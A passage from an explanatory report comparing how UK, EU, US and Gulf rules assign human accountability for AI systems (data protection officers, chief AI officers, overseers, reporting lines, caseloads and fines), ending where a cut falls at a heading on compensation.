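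A data protection officer cannot veto a system and is not personally responsible for the organisation's breaches. If a hospital's officer advises against a triage tool and the board buys it anyway, the hospital is responsible for the result.

A UK senior manager is useful because they control the business, but a data protection officer has to be independent of that control, and the law protects this independence. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that an officer has a conflict of interest if their other duties include deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data. A head of recruitment who chose the ranking tool therefore could not also be the officer who monitors it.

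The previous UK government's data protection bill would have abolished the data protection officer and required organisations carrying out high-risk processing to appoint a "senior responsible individual" from senior management. The bill fell when Parliament dissolved in 2024, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 did not include the change.

#### Dubai's autonomous systems officer

Dubai's financial centre, the DIFC, requires an organisation that uses an AI system for high-risk processing of personal data to appoint an autonomous systems officer. The officer's skills, status and tasks must be broadly those of a data protection officer. This rule, Regulation 10 of the DIFC's Data Protection Regulations, has been in force since 1 September 2023, according to Clyde & Co's *DIFC enacts landmark regulation for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems* (2023).

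Under the DIFC's data protection law, a data protection officer has much the same independence and tasks as in the EU, including direct access to senior management. An autonomous systems officer should therefore be able to warn a firm's directors that a recruitment tool is unsafe. The officer is an expert adviser, however, so the directors decide whether to stop using the tool, and the regulation does not name an accountable executive.

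Mayer Brown's *AI Regulation in the DIFC* (2026) notes that Regulation 10 borrows concepts from UK and EU data protection law and from OECD guidelines. That should help international firms, which could build the new role on their existing data protection teams. But experience with privacy notices does not prepare someone to judge whether a model's error rate is acceptable. A firm that only gave its data protection officer a second title could meet the formal requirement but gain little from it.

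The rules may soon change. The DIFC consulted until 18 July 2026 on amendments to Regulation 10 and on a new Regulation 11 about accreditation and certification, according to Hadef & Partners' *AI and data privacy*. In August, Noqta's *Dubai's DIFC Tightens AI Data Rules as Regulation 10 Enters Full Enforcement* (2026) described the amendments as moving towards enactment. The officer requirement dates from 2023, although the same article says the regime "now requires" one.

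### Boards and senior management in Qatar and the UAE

The Gulf's central banks hold more senior people responsible. Qatar's AI guideline of September 2024 makes the board and senior management accountable for the outcomes and decisions of a financial firm's AI systems. The firm must also have a body to oversee AI. Pinsent Masons describe this as a dedicated function, but according to a Library of Congress briefing (2024), the firm can give the task to an existing body. A small insurer in Doha could therefore use its risk committee.

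The guideline covers systems that a firm develops, buys or outsources, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Artificial Intelligence Guideline on Regulating the use of Artificial Intelligence*. A bank's directors would still be responsible for a credit-scoring tool bought from a foreign supplier. The bank also needs the central bank's approval before it deploys a high-risk system. The directors therefore have a practical reason to understand the system beforehand, since the regulator may question the bank before any customer is harmed.

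The Central Bank of the UAE (CBUAE) issued a guidance note on AI and machine learning on 11 February 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *UAE Central Bank publishes responsible AI guidance for financial sector*). The CBUAE says the note covers all licensed financial institutions. Its principles include effective human oversight. Boards and senior management "remain accountable" for AI systems and their outcomes, according to Plenitude Consulting's *CBUAE Issues New AI and ML Guidance for Financial Institutions* (2026). The central bank also expects institutions to align their AI governance with its existing standards for managing models.

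The note has less legal force than Qatar's binding guideline, but both texts make it hard for directors to leave AI to the IT department. The descriptions of these texts include nothing like the UK's statement of responsibilities, which links each part of the business to one person. If ten directors share responsibility for a faulty scoring tool, each may reasonably assume another was monitoring it. A bank in Doha or Dubai can avoid this by recording which executive reports to the board on each system.

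Abu Dhabi's financial centre, the ADGM, may go on to set rules for companies outside finance. TradeArabia's *ADGM publishes Discussion Paper on AI firms governance* (9 December 2026) reports that the centre's Registration Authority has published a discussion paper on the regulatory governance of AI companies. A discussion paper invites comments and creates no duties, so this one does not require companies in the zone to appoint anyone.

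### Chief AI officers in US federal agencies

In the United States, Memorandum M-25-21 requires each federal agency to appoint a chief AI officer or keep the one it has. The White House's Office of Management and Budget issued it in April 2025, under the Trump administration, to replace a 2024 Biden administration memorandum that had introduced the requirement.

The chief AI officer's main power is to waive a minimum practice for a particular "high-impact" AI system, meaning one whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies had until April 2026 to apply these practices, which include testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring and human oversight. For each waiver, the officer must explain in writing why following the practice would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work,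 keep track of the waiver and report it to the budget office.

A benefits agency might want to use AI to flag suspicious claims before it has finished testing the system. Its chief AI officer could delay the launch by refusing a waiver, but a data protection officer has no comparable power.

But under the memorandum, the chief AI officers who can waive safeguards are also supposed to promote the use of AI in their agencies. Many agencies gave the post to an existing chief information or data officer, who may have sponsored the system that a waiver would cover. The largest agencies must have a governance board under their deputy head, which provides some internal check.

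Chief AI officers answer within the executive branch, to the head of their agency and the budget office. Unlike the senior managers whom the FCA and PRA approve, they do not need approval from an independent regulator. The memorandum, M-25-21, does not give members of the public a right to sue. The budget office can change the role without asking Congress. M-25-21 replaced a version that was only a year old, so a contractor or agency that relies on it should check that it is still current.

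### Four responsibilities in the EU code of practice

The European Union's most detailed description of who should manage AI risk applies to a handful of companies. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for model providers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter is for providers of the most capable models, which could create "systemic" risks such as helping someone to make a biological weapon. In Commitment 8, companies that sign the chapter agree to allocate four responsibilities:

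| Responsibility | What it involves | Who can hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks | A committee of the supervisory board, or another independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | Executives who run the activities that create them, such as the head of research |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the risk owners and checking their work | An executive such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run those activities |
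| Assurance | Telling the board or another independent body whether the process is adequate | The head of internal audit or an external auditor, for example |

The arrangement in the last column is presumed sufficient under the code. A company may organise itself differently if the arrangement suits its structure and risks, and smaller companies have simpler options. Signatories must also give the people concerned enough money, staff and access to information.

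Commitment 8 addresses the conflict that the US memorandum leaves unresolved. The head of research is responsible for the risks of a new model because they can change how the company builds it, but they are also under pressure to release it. A second executive without that pressure therefore monitors the work. The banks that objected to the PRA's first draft wanted a similar separation.

The code does not require a company to submit a named executive to the Commission's AI Office for approval, and the AI Office's powers apply to the company. Commitment 8 does not cover organisations that use the models. The employer in Lyon has no duty to copy it, although a large employer could divide responsibilities in the same way, with the head of recruitment owning the risks of the ranking chatbot and a compliance officer monitoring them.

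### Powers and lines of accountability compared

| Rule | Who is appointed or responsible | Main power over AI | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK senior managers regime | Individual managers whom a regulator approves | Whatever their job gives them | FCA or PRA, personally |
| SS1/23 | One or more senior managers at covered banks | Running the bank's controls on models | PRA, personally |
| GDPR and UK GDPR | Data protection officer | Advising and monitoring | Highest management; contact for the regulator |
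| DIFC Regulation 10 | Autonomous systems officer | Advising and monitoring | Senior management; contact for the Commissioner |
| Qatar Central Bank guideline | Board and senior management | Control of the firm | Central bank |
| UAE central bank note | Board and senior management | Control of the institution | Central bank |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Chief AI officer | Granting or refusing waivers | Agency head and budget office |
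| EU code, Commitment 8 | Executives, a board committee and auditors | Managing or checking systemic risks | The company's board |

Only the UK rules for finance clearly make an individual accountable in the full sense, which means having to answer to an outside regulator. The Qatari and UAE texts place that duty on a group, and most of the other rules provide for a specialist who answers to the organisation's own leaders.

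### Evidence that naming a person changes conduct

Most of the evidence on the UK regime comes from the people it covers. In the PRA's 2020 evaluation, the large majority of firms that responded said the regime had improved behaviour. That is encouraging, but firms have a reason to praise a regime to the regulator that runs it. Banks were also adjusting to many other reforms after the financial crisis, so the survey cannot isolate the effect of naming individuals.

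Experiments provide firmer evidence, although on a different group of people. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave people a simulated flying task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Participants who knew they would have to account for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, missed fewer problems and followed fewer bad instructions. This result is more promising than those from studies of warnings and training, in which people who knew about automation bias were still misled.

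Those participants were doing the task themselves. A bank's senior manager does not review loan applications, so holding the manager accountable can improve the reviews only indirectly, for example if the manager hires more officers or asks for error rates. It could also make the reviews worse if a nervous manager made officers justify every override but not every agreement.

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the psychological research in 1999 and found that accountability encourages careful thinking only under certain conditions. It works best when people know in advance that they must justify to a well-informed audience how they reached a decision, and don't know that audience's opinion. People tend to say what the audience wants to hear if they know what that is, and to defend what they did if they have already committed themselves.

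On this evidence, the UK test is sensibly designed, because it is based on the steps a manager took, so not every bad outcome leads to punishment. The FCA's examples of good practice are harder to judge, because they help uncertain managers, but some managers may copy them to satisfy the regulator without thinking about their own systems.

A post can exist without much authority, as the example of data protection officers shows. European data protection authorities examined the role together in 2023 and received more than 17,000 responses from organisations and officers. Many officers reported adequate conditions, but the authorities found that others lacked resources, had conflicting duties or did not report regularly to senior management. These problems persisted five years after the GDPR took effect, even though it expressly forbids most of them.

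There still seems to be no direct evidence on whether naming an accountable person improves the oversight of AI. A useful study would compare how quickly similar banks detect and correct faulty models with and without a named senior manager. SS1/23 is a possible starting point because it covers only some banks, but those banks are generally larger and have more specialists, so a researcher would have to separate the effect of the named manager from the effect of those resources.

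## Roles and decisions the rules leave undefined

Outside finance, few rules specify who in an organisation must make a particular decision about AI. The EU AI Act requires a deployer to assign an overseer, suspend a risky system and, in some cases, assess a system's effects on fundamental rights. It does not specify who chooses the overseer, orders the suspension or signs the assessment.

### What providers must write down and deployers need not

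Article 17 requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, which is a documented set of policies and procedures for complying with the Act. Under Article 17(1)(m), in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, this must include "an accountability framework setting out the responsibilities of the management and other staff". The framework has to cover every other part of the quality management system, including testing, data management, risk management and incident reporting.

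Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a CV-sorting tool would need a document showing who decides that test results are good enough and who reports a serious incident. The provider can choose these people freely, and Article 17(2) lets a smaller provider use a simpler arrangement. But it must keep the documentation for 10 years after the system goes on sale, so an authority investigating in 2035 could find out who was responsible in 2028. A bank that builds its own system can mostly rely on the governance rules in EU financial services law instead.

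Deployers have no equivalent duty. The closest provision is Article 27(1)(f), which requires a fundamental rights impact assessment to describe what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including its "arrangements for internal governance". It applies only to deployers that must carry out an assessment, and covers only their response to those risks.

An employer in Lyon that uses a chatbot to rank CVs would have to write an accountability framework if it became the chatbot's provider, but not if it remained the deployer. The same recruiters could be using the same chatbot in both cases.

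The Act is much more specific about the organisations that check AI systems. Notified bodies are outside organisations that assess some high-risk systems before sale. Article 31 requires their reporting lines and division of responsibilities to ensure confidence in their work. It also bars their top managers and assessment staff from direct involvement in designing, marketing or using high-risk systems. National authorities decide which organisations can become notified bodies, and Article 28(4) requires those decisions to be made by different people from those who assessed the organisations.

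The EU's legislators therefore knew how to write rules on reporting lines and independence, so it is fair to read the absence of such rules for deployers as a choice. Article 26(3), as published by the European Commission, supports this reading because it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when implementing human oversight.

Makers of the most capable general-purpose models have more guidance. Their voluntary code lists four responsibilities for managing risk, and the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) adds a detailed checklist for allocating them. The report focuses on that part of the code because it finds the greatest need for clarification there. If these few large technology companies need a checklist to allocate four listed responsibilities, a hospital with no list is likely to find allocation harder.

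### Approving a system and signing its risk assessment

The Act generally does not require anyone at the deployer to approve a high-risk system before staff use it. However, under Article 26(10), a police force that uses AI to look for a suspect in recordings must ask an outside body, either a court or an administrative authority, for authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. The force does not need authorisation to identify a potential suspect for the first time from objective facts linked to the offence.

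Article 26 of the EU AI Act does not expressly require an organisation to list its AI systems, but an organisation cannot control approvals without such a list. A manager could, for example, start using a recruitment tool on a free trial without telling anyone. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, Sharma describes asking a room of staff to name every AI system in use. They list three or four obvious ones, and then the human resources team mentions a screening tool it is piloting.

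Article 27 of the EU AI Act makes the deployer, as an organisation, responsible for completing a fundamental rights impact assessment, but does not specify who must sign it. Recital 96, part of the Act's preamble, suggests that the deployer could involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations, but is less clear about who inside the organisation must take responsibility for the result. The final version of the European Commission's template, which deployers will have to use, could settle this by including a line for the approver's name.

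UK data protection law also does not specify who signs off a data protection impact assessment. The ICO's optional sample template has spaces for the names of the people who approved the safeguards, accepted the remaining risks, and accepted or overruled the data protection officer's advice. Recording who overruled the advice is particularly useful, because managers are more likely to read a warning if they have to sign a decision to ignore it.

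Saudi Arabia's risk management framework requires a formal decision to approve, limit or stop a system, but Gowling WLG's account identifies no post that must make it. Organisations that adopt the country's separate AI Ethics Principles must appoint a responsible AI officer and an AI system assessor to assess and monitor compliance, according to GCC BDI's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority reveals AI Ethics Principles*. Morrison Foerster's *Saudi Arabia* also describes a requirement to nominate people for AI ethics roles. However, these roles belong to a soft-law scheme, and registering with SDAIA to earn a compliance badge is optional.

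A Saudi occupational standard defines 16 data and AI jobs, including chief AI officer and AI ethicist, according to CMS. An employer could use it to write a job description, but would still have to decide whether its chief AI officer can block a launch that the sales director wants.

### Stopping the system and paying for it

Under the AI Act, the overseer should be able to interrupt a high-risk system, and the deployer should suspend one that may present a risk. The Act does not specify how long the overseer can keep the system off or who in the organisation can restart it.

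The power to stop a system may also be worth little if the overseer has to bear the consequences. The bank in Lille expects its loan-scoring tool to handle 40,000 applications a year, or about 182 on each working day. If the tool is off, its two loan officers have to decide all of them:

| | Tool running | Tool stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Applications that need an officer | 20 a day | 182 a day |
| Work at 15 minutes each | 5 hours | About 45 hours |
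| Officers needed, at six hours of casework each | 1 | 8 |
| Applications the two officers leave undecided | None | 134 a day |

If an officer stopped the tool because of a suspicious pattern, managers could see a queue by the evening. The harm from leaving it on would be uncertain and fall on applicants, so a sensible officer might well wait for more evidence.

The bank could reduce that pressure by agreeing in advance that either officer may stop the tool for one working day without permission, and that the head of lending must decide within that day whether it stays off. The backlog should count against the lending department's targets, not the officer's.

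The AI Act does not expressly protect overseers from dismissal for doing their job, whereas the GDPR does protect data protection officers in this way. EU whistleblowing law protects people who report breaches of the Act, but it may not cover an overseer who switches off a tool because its scores look odd, since doing so does not necessarily count as reporting a breach.

Few of the organisations that Sharma has assessed seem to have defined a threshold for suspending a system or an escalation path. When Sharma asks about either, "the room often goes quiet". Those assessments covered only about a dozen organisations, too few to show how common the problem is.

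### Reporting lines and independence

The overseer may be the first to notice a fault, but the deployer as an organisation has to inform the provider and the authority. The Act does not specify how the overseer should report the fault within the organisation. At the hospital in Porto, a nurse who noticed the triage tool ranking older patients too low might tell the ward manager, who would ask the IT department, which would open a support ticket with the supplier. All three would have acted reasonably, but nobody would have told the market surveillance authority.

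Sharma finds that companies often offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. A chart shows who manages whom, but not who reviews the system's output, what should make that person intervene or where a warning goes next. Sharma looks for written answers to those questions and for a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

The overseer might not be an employee. McClune describes companies that dismissed senior staff to pay for AI, then hired them back as contractors to supervise the software that had replaced them. McClune also cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that 30% of employees replaced by AI will be rehired by 2029, but gives no figures for how many become overseers. A contractor may know the work well, but is poorly placed to object if the manager who bought the software also decides whether to renew the contract.

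Article 26(2) does not require the overseer to be independent of the business unit that uses the system, and its requirements for competence and authority can conflict. Someone inside the unit is more likely to be competent, but a recruiter who must fill 30 vacancies by June has a reason to accept the system's ranking of candidates and may lack real authority to slow the team down.

A larger employer could keep the recruiter as overseer, reporting to the head of recruitment on hiring and to the compliance officer on oversight. The recruiter could take a concern to the compliance officer without asking permission. The compliance officer would need to see the override records regularly, because staff easily forget a reporting line they use only in emergencies.

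### Caseloads

No general rule in the EU, the UK or the Gulf limits how many cases one overseer may handle. The AI Act requires "necessary support" for overseers, and the ICO's draft guidance calls for a reviewer to consider every decision, but neither sets a minimum time per case.

Laws can set workload limits. In the United States, federal rules cap the work of laboratory staff who examine slides, such as cervical smears, for signs of cancer. One person may examine no more than 100 slides by eye in 24 hours and must spend at least eight hours on that many, an average of 4.8 minutes a slide. The laboratory's technical supervisor must also set a limit for each screener, based on their performance, and reassess it at least every six months. Laboratories may not use the legal maximum as a performance target.

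Slide screening resembles AI oversight because most slides are normal and the screener has to notice the few that are not. CVs, loans and X-rays take different amounts of time to review, so a single numerical limit could not cover them all. A personal limit would transfer more easily. A deployer could set one for each overseer and lower it if the overseer started missing errors.

### Systems shared by several departments

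The AI Act treats an organisation as one deployer, however many departments use the system. Suppose that at the employer in Leeds, human resources uses the CV-ranking chatbot, IT maintains its prompt, procurement manages the contract and the legal team keeps the data protection impact assessment. IT then edits the prompt to give more weight to recent experience, without realising that the change matters and without human resources knowing about it. Applicants who took career breaks may drop down the ranking as a result.

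Under UK data protection law, organisations that jointly decide how to use personal data must agree which of them will meet each duty, but the law does not require this of departments within one organisation.

Responsibility can be just as unclear within a corporate group. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) mentions local subsidiaries that use a system their parent company selected and controls. A subsidiary in Madrid that used such a system to rank its own applicants would probably be a deployer, but might need its parent's help to switch the system off. The group should record who can switch it off before the subsidiary starts using it.

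Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, studied a municipality preparing to use an AI recruitment tool. They observe that the Act's division between provider and deployer is rarely clear-cut in practice, because organisations adapt systems after delivery and may be both developer and user. Common governance templates, including one from the European Commission, tend to cover either providers or deployers, but not both.

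Brännström and colleagues propose judging a system by whether people in each role can get answers to the questions their role gives them reason to ask. A candidate wants to know why they were rejected, a recruiter how the scores arose and an auditor whether all candidates received equal treatment. Their method is mathematical and concerns transparency, but an employer could use the same questions to check who is responsible for each part of the system, by assigning each question to one department and asking that department for an answer. If human resources and IT each refer the auditor to the other, nobody is yet responsible for that part.

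### Where the texts give an answer

The table compares the main texts on the seven questions. "Named" means the text answers the question directly, "implied" means its other duties suggest an answer, and "silent" means the organisation has to decide.

| Question | EU AI Act, for deployers | UK data protection law | Gulf AI rules and guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves a deployment? | Silent; named for police searches of recordings (a court or authority) | Silent | Named for high-risk systems at Qatari financial firms (the central bank); implied in the Saudi framework, which requires a formal decision |
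| Who signs the risk assessment? | Silent | Implied: someone acting for the controller, after the data protection officer's advice | Implied: the AI system assessor in the Saudi ethics principles |
| Who may stop the system? | Implied: the overseer interrupts it and the organisation suspends it | Silent; a reviewer can change individual decisions | Implied: whoever takes the formal decision in the Saudi framework |
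| To whom does the overseer report? | Silent | Silent; named for the data protection officer (highest management) | Implied at Qatari financial firms: the body that oversees AI |
| Must the overseer be independent of the business unit? | Silent | Silent; named for the data protection officer (yes) | Silent; implied for the autonomous systems officer in Dubai's financial centre (yes) |
| How many cases may one person oversee? | Silent | Silent | Silent |
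| Who owns a shared system? | Silent | Silent | Implied: each safeguard in the Saudi framework has an owner, but the system as a whole may not |

The Gulf column has the most answers, but Saudi Arabia's come from guidance that organisations can ignore without a penalty. The UK column would have more answers for financial firms, whose regulators approve individual managers. The UAE's Cabinet could add binding answers for federal bodies when it issues rules on supervisory responsibility under the December 2026 law.

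The European Commission may fill some of the gaps in the EU rules with guidance. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists planned guidelines on the obligations of providers and deployers. These could recommend a signatory or a reporting line but not make either compulsory.

### The case for leaving the choice to organisations

The main argument for leaving these roles undefined is that organisations differ too much for one structure to suit them all. A ministry may have a legal department, an internal audit team and hundreds of people using one system. In a dental practice with six staff, the owner may buy the software, assess its risks, oversee it and answer complaints. A rule requiring different people to approve and oversee a system would be easy for the ministry to follow but might force the practice to hire a consultant.

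Okoro and Radeljić also point out that some guidance on the Act assumes an organisation already has a list of its AI systems and access to specialist legal, technical and assurance staff. They consider this more likely at a multinational than at a smaller financial firm or a local subsidiary. Their study concerns organisations outside the EU, but small companies within it may lack the same specialists.

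Compulsory posts can exist largely in name, as some under-resourced data protection officers have found. Member states also have different rules on company boards and the rights of workers' representatives, so a single EU structure might fit badly with national law.

These are good reasons not to prescribe a particular post or committee, but weaker reasons to let an organisation leave the questions unanswered. Providers already have to write down who is responsible for what, and the Act lets small providers do this simply. A similar rule for deployers might take the dental practice half an hour to follow, because the owner could enter the same name beside most of the questions.

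### The moral crumple zone

Gaps in the rules also affect who takes the blame when a system fails. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the American anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares people who supervise automated systems to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

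One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft while trying to fly it by hand. Much of the public discussion was about their errors. Elish argued that automation had contributed by leaving pilots with little practice at the kind of flying they suddenly had to do.

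A more recent case is less clear-cut. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at a phone, and in 2023 pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors had found no basis in 2019 for charging the company. But US accident investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture and its supervision of the drivers, and a few months before the crash the company had gone from two people to one in each test car. The driver could have prevented the death by watching the road, but Uber was better placed to expect that someone alone in a car that nearly always drove itself would stop watching.

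The same could happen to the recruiter at the Leeds employer. Suppose the chatbot ranks women too low for six months, and the recruiter named as reviewer approves every shortlist. If the employer never recorded who chose the tool, how long each review should take or who could switch the tool off, the recruiter's approvals may be the only evidence of anyone's decisions, so an investigator would start with them.

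The AI Act places no duty on the individual overseer, so an EU employer could not defend itself simply by blaming the recruiter who oversees its hiring tool. The employer could still discipline the recruiter, and newspapers could still name them. The best protection is to compare what the organisation expects of each overseer with what they can do. An organisation that holds a recruiter responsible for biased rankings has to show them the full ranking, give them time to read it and let them stop the tool.

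Gardhouse and colleagues analyse a different failure, the "many hands" problem, in which so many people contribute to a result that nobody is clearly responsible for it. They argue that AI agents make this worse because different companies build the model, turn it into an agent and deploy it. In their view, the Act's reliance on providers to disclose information does not adequately address the problem. An organisation could have both problems if nobody takes responsibility while the system runs and the overseer then bears all of it after a failure.

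### ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework as templates

Many organisations start from one of two voluntary documents. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for managing AI, and an organisation can pay an outside body to certify that it complies. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, is free and has no certification scheme.

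ISO/IEC 42001 requires top management to assign responsibilities for AI and tell staff about them. Designated managers must approve the plan for treating risks and accept the risks that remain, which largely settles who signs off. The standard also includes a control for staff to report concerns about an AI system, and it requires impartial internal audits. Its guidance lists human oversight, impact assessments and supplier relationships among the areas that may need a defined role.

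The NIST framework covers more of the seven questions. It calls for:

- senior executives to take responsibility for decisions about AI risk
- clear, documented roles and lines of communication
- a decision on whether deployment should go ahead
- assigned responsibility for overriding or switching off a system that does not work as intended
- regular assessments that involve independent assessors or experts who did not build the system

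Neither document sets a caseload or specifies which post should hold the role. An auditor can confirm that an organisation has assigned a role, but will find it harder to tell whether the person assigned would carry it out under pressure. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create a legal presumption that a deployer has complied with the AI Act.

The employer in Lyon could use either document to write a one-page record like this:

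| Question | The employer's answer |
|---|---|
| Approval | The human resources director approves the chatbot and any new use of it |
| Risk assessment | The head of recruitment signs; the compliance officer records any disagreement |
| Stopping the chatbot | Any trained recruiter can stop it for one working day; the director decides whether it stays off |
| Reporting | Recruiters report faults to the compliance officer, who informs the provider and the authority |
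| Independence | The compliance officer has no hiring targets and checks a sample of rejected applicants each month |
| Caseload | No more than 70 CVs a day for each recruiter, reassessed every six months |
| Ownership | The head of recruitment; IT needs their written agreement to change the prompt |

In the record, stopping the chatbot and deciding whether to keep it off are separate roles. A recruiter who suspects a problem can stop it immediately, and the person who controls the hiring budget then has to deal with the consequences. The employer would need a deputy for each role, since a director on holiday could not make the decision within a day.

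Sharma advises organisations with few staff to first list their systems, then record why each one is or is not high-risk, then name overseers for the riskiest uses, and then test whether monitoring, logging and escalation work. Sharma also recommends 16 non-binding practical guides that Spain's AI supervisory agency published in December 2025.

### Who owns AI governance in practice

Surveys suggest that organisations usually share responsibility for AI among several people. In a McKinsey survey from July 2024, 28% of respondents whose organisations used AI said the chief executive was responsible for overseeing AI governance, and 17% said the board was. On average, respondents said two leaders were in charge. The chief executive was less likely to be responsible at larger companies.

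UK financial firms divide responsibility further. The Bank of England and the FCA surveyed about 120 firms and found in November 2024 that 84% of those using AI had a person accountable for their AI framework. In 72% of firms, executive leaders were accountable for particular uses of AI, but most firms reported three or more accountable people or bodies. These firms operate under the senior managers regime, which holds named individuals responsible, yet most have not put AI under one person.

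Sharing works best if each person has a different task. An executive might approve systems while a risk committee monitors them.

Committees are common too. In a Gartner poll of more than 1,800 executives at a June 2024 webinar, 55% said their organisation had an AI board. People who attend a webinar on AI are probably more interested in the subject than most, so the true share may have been lower. A committee is well suited to approving systems and settling disputes between departments because it brings them together, but one that meets monthly cannot stop a system quickly enough when a nurse notices a dangerous ranking at night.

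All three surveys date from 2024, and organisations have since given AI agents much more to do. The published figures also describe general responsibility for AI, which is easier to assign than the authority to switch off a particular system and leave it off.

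## Fines, personal sanctions and compensation when duties are not met

An organisation that never decides who oversees its AI system may face a fine, a claim for compensation or, in UK finance, action against one of its managers. It may also face no penalty. The outcome depends on the country, the sector and the provision it broke.

### Which EU duties have a fixed fine

Under Article 99 of the AI Act, an authority can fine a deployer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching Article 26. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. If the employer in Lyon is such a company and has a turnover of €40 million, its fine could be at most €1.2 million.

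Articles 4 and 27 are missing from the list of provisions with this fine, as Osborne Clarke's consolidated text shows:

| Duty | Maximum fine in Article 99 |
|---|---|
| Deployer assigns overseers, follows instructions, monitors, keeps logs and suspends (Article 26) | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Provider manages risks and designs for oversight (Articles 9 and 14, through Article 16) | €15 million or 3% |
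| Original provider helps a firm that becomes the provider (Article 25(2)) | €15 million or 3%, since the 2026 amendment |
| Deployer assesses effects on fundamental rights (Article 27) | None set |
| Provider or deployer supports AI literacy (Article 4) | None set |
| Provider reports serious incidents (Article 73) | None set |
| Any organisation gives accurate answers to an authority's request | €7.5 million or 1% |

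Organisations can still be penalised for breaching duties that have no set fine amount. Article 99(1) requires each member state to lay down "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" penalties for any infringement of the Act, which can include warnings and other non-monetary measures. France could therefore fine the bank in Lille for skipping its fundamental rights impact assessment, while another member state could give a bank a warning for the same omission.

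The omission of Articles 4 and 27 looks deliberate, because legislators left them out again when they amended the list in 2026 to add the duties in Article 25. Until the high-risk rules start in December 2027, the penalty for giving staff no AI training therefore depends entirely on national law.

Article 99(7) of the EU AI Act requires authorities setting a fine to consider how many people the breach affected, whether the organisation was negligent, what safeguards it had and whether it reported the breach itself. A written record of who oversees the system and what training they received could therefore reduce a fine. Member states also decide how far authorities can fine public bodies, so the public hospital in Porto might pay nothing for a failure that would cost a private hospital millions.

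### What the AI Office can fine

Since the 2026 amendment, the Commission's AI Office has had sole responsibility for supervising most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. Under Article 75c, in the text on EUR-Lex, it can fine these companies for breaching "any applicable provision", including provisions not listed in Article 99. The limit is again €15 million or 3% of turnover, so these companies face a set maximum fine for breaching Articles 4 and 27.

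The AI Office can also impose daily payments of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover until the company complies. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records and question staff. A company under investigation can offer commitments, which the AI Office may make binding instead of finding a breach. The AI Office must publish its decisions and name the companies.

These powers cover a deployer only if it is also the system's provider or belongs to the same undertaking as the provider (broadly, the same corporate group). The preamble links the AI Office's role to its existing control over general-purpose models, and leaves other deployers "subject to national supervision and enforcement". It makes sense to investigate a model's maker and its sister companies together. National authorities are closer to the many thousands of employers, banks and hospitals that only buy AI,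 although this reason does not appear in the preamble.

As a result, two companies can face different penalties for the same failure. Suppose an AI company uses a chatbot built on its own model to rank its job applicants, and does nothing to support its recruiters' AI literacy. The AI Office could fine it up to 3% of turnover. If the employer in Lyon did the same with its licensed chatbot, any fine would depend on French rules. Even if that employer became the chatbot's provider, the AI Office would not normally take over enforcement, because another company developed the model.

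The same division applies to ChatGPT. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has designated it a very large online search engine, which brings it under the AI Office's supervision. An employer that uses ChatGPT but is unrelated to its provider still answers to a national authority.

### How many member states have an authority

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves the outside bodies that check AI systems. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, nine of the 27 had designated both by 17 June 2026. Another 12 had made partial progress and six had designated neither. France, one of the 12, had only a legislative proposal.

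Germany's implementing law took effect on 29 July, bringing the total to about ten. Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring* reports that the agency now supervises AI systems and handles complaints.

Other counts differ because they measure different things. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found in March that the Commission's list named a single contact point for only eight member states. Three of the eight were still awaiting final national approval, according to a version of that list in the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*.

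*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026), a database published in September, gives a more optimistic picture. It lists 41 market surveillance authorities across the European Union, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. However, it names lead bodies for Austria, Belgium and Estonia, which had appointed none as of June. Those countries may have appointed them over the summer, or the database may include bodies that governments have earmarked but not yet appointed.

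Designating an authority in law may not be enough to enforce these duties. The Future of Life Institute counts Denmark's designation of authorities as complete because a 2025 law named three. But *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), in the Danish newspaper B.T., reported on 6 August that Denmark still had no national supervisor and no route for complaints. The 2025 law may cover only part of the EU AI Act. There seems to be no count of how many authorities have the staff to inspect an employer.

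The Act lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority, but a rejected job applicant cannot do this until the member state has designated one. The Commission can start infringement proceedings against a state that has not done so, though these would not immediately help the applicant.

### Compensation in the EU

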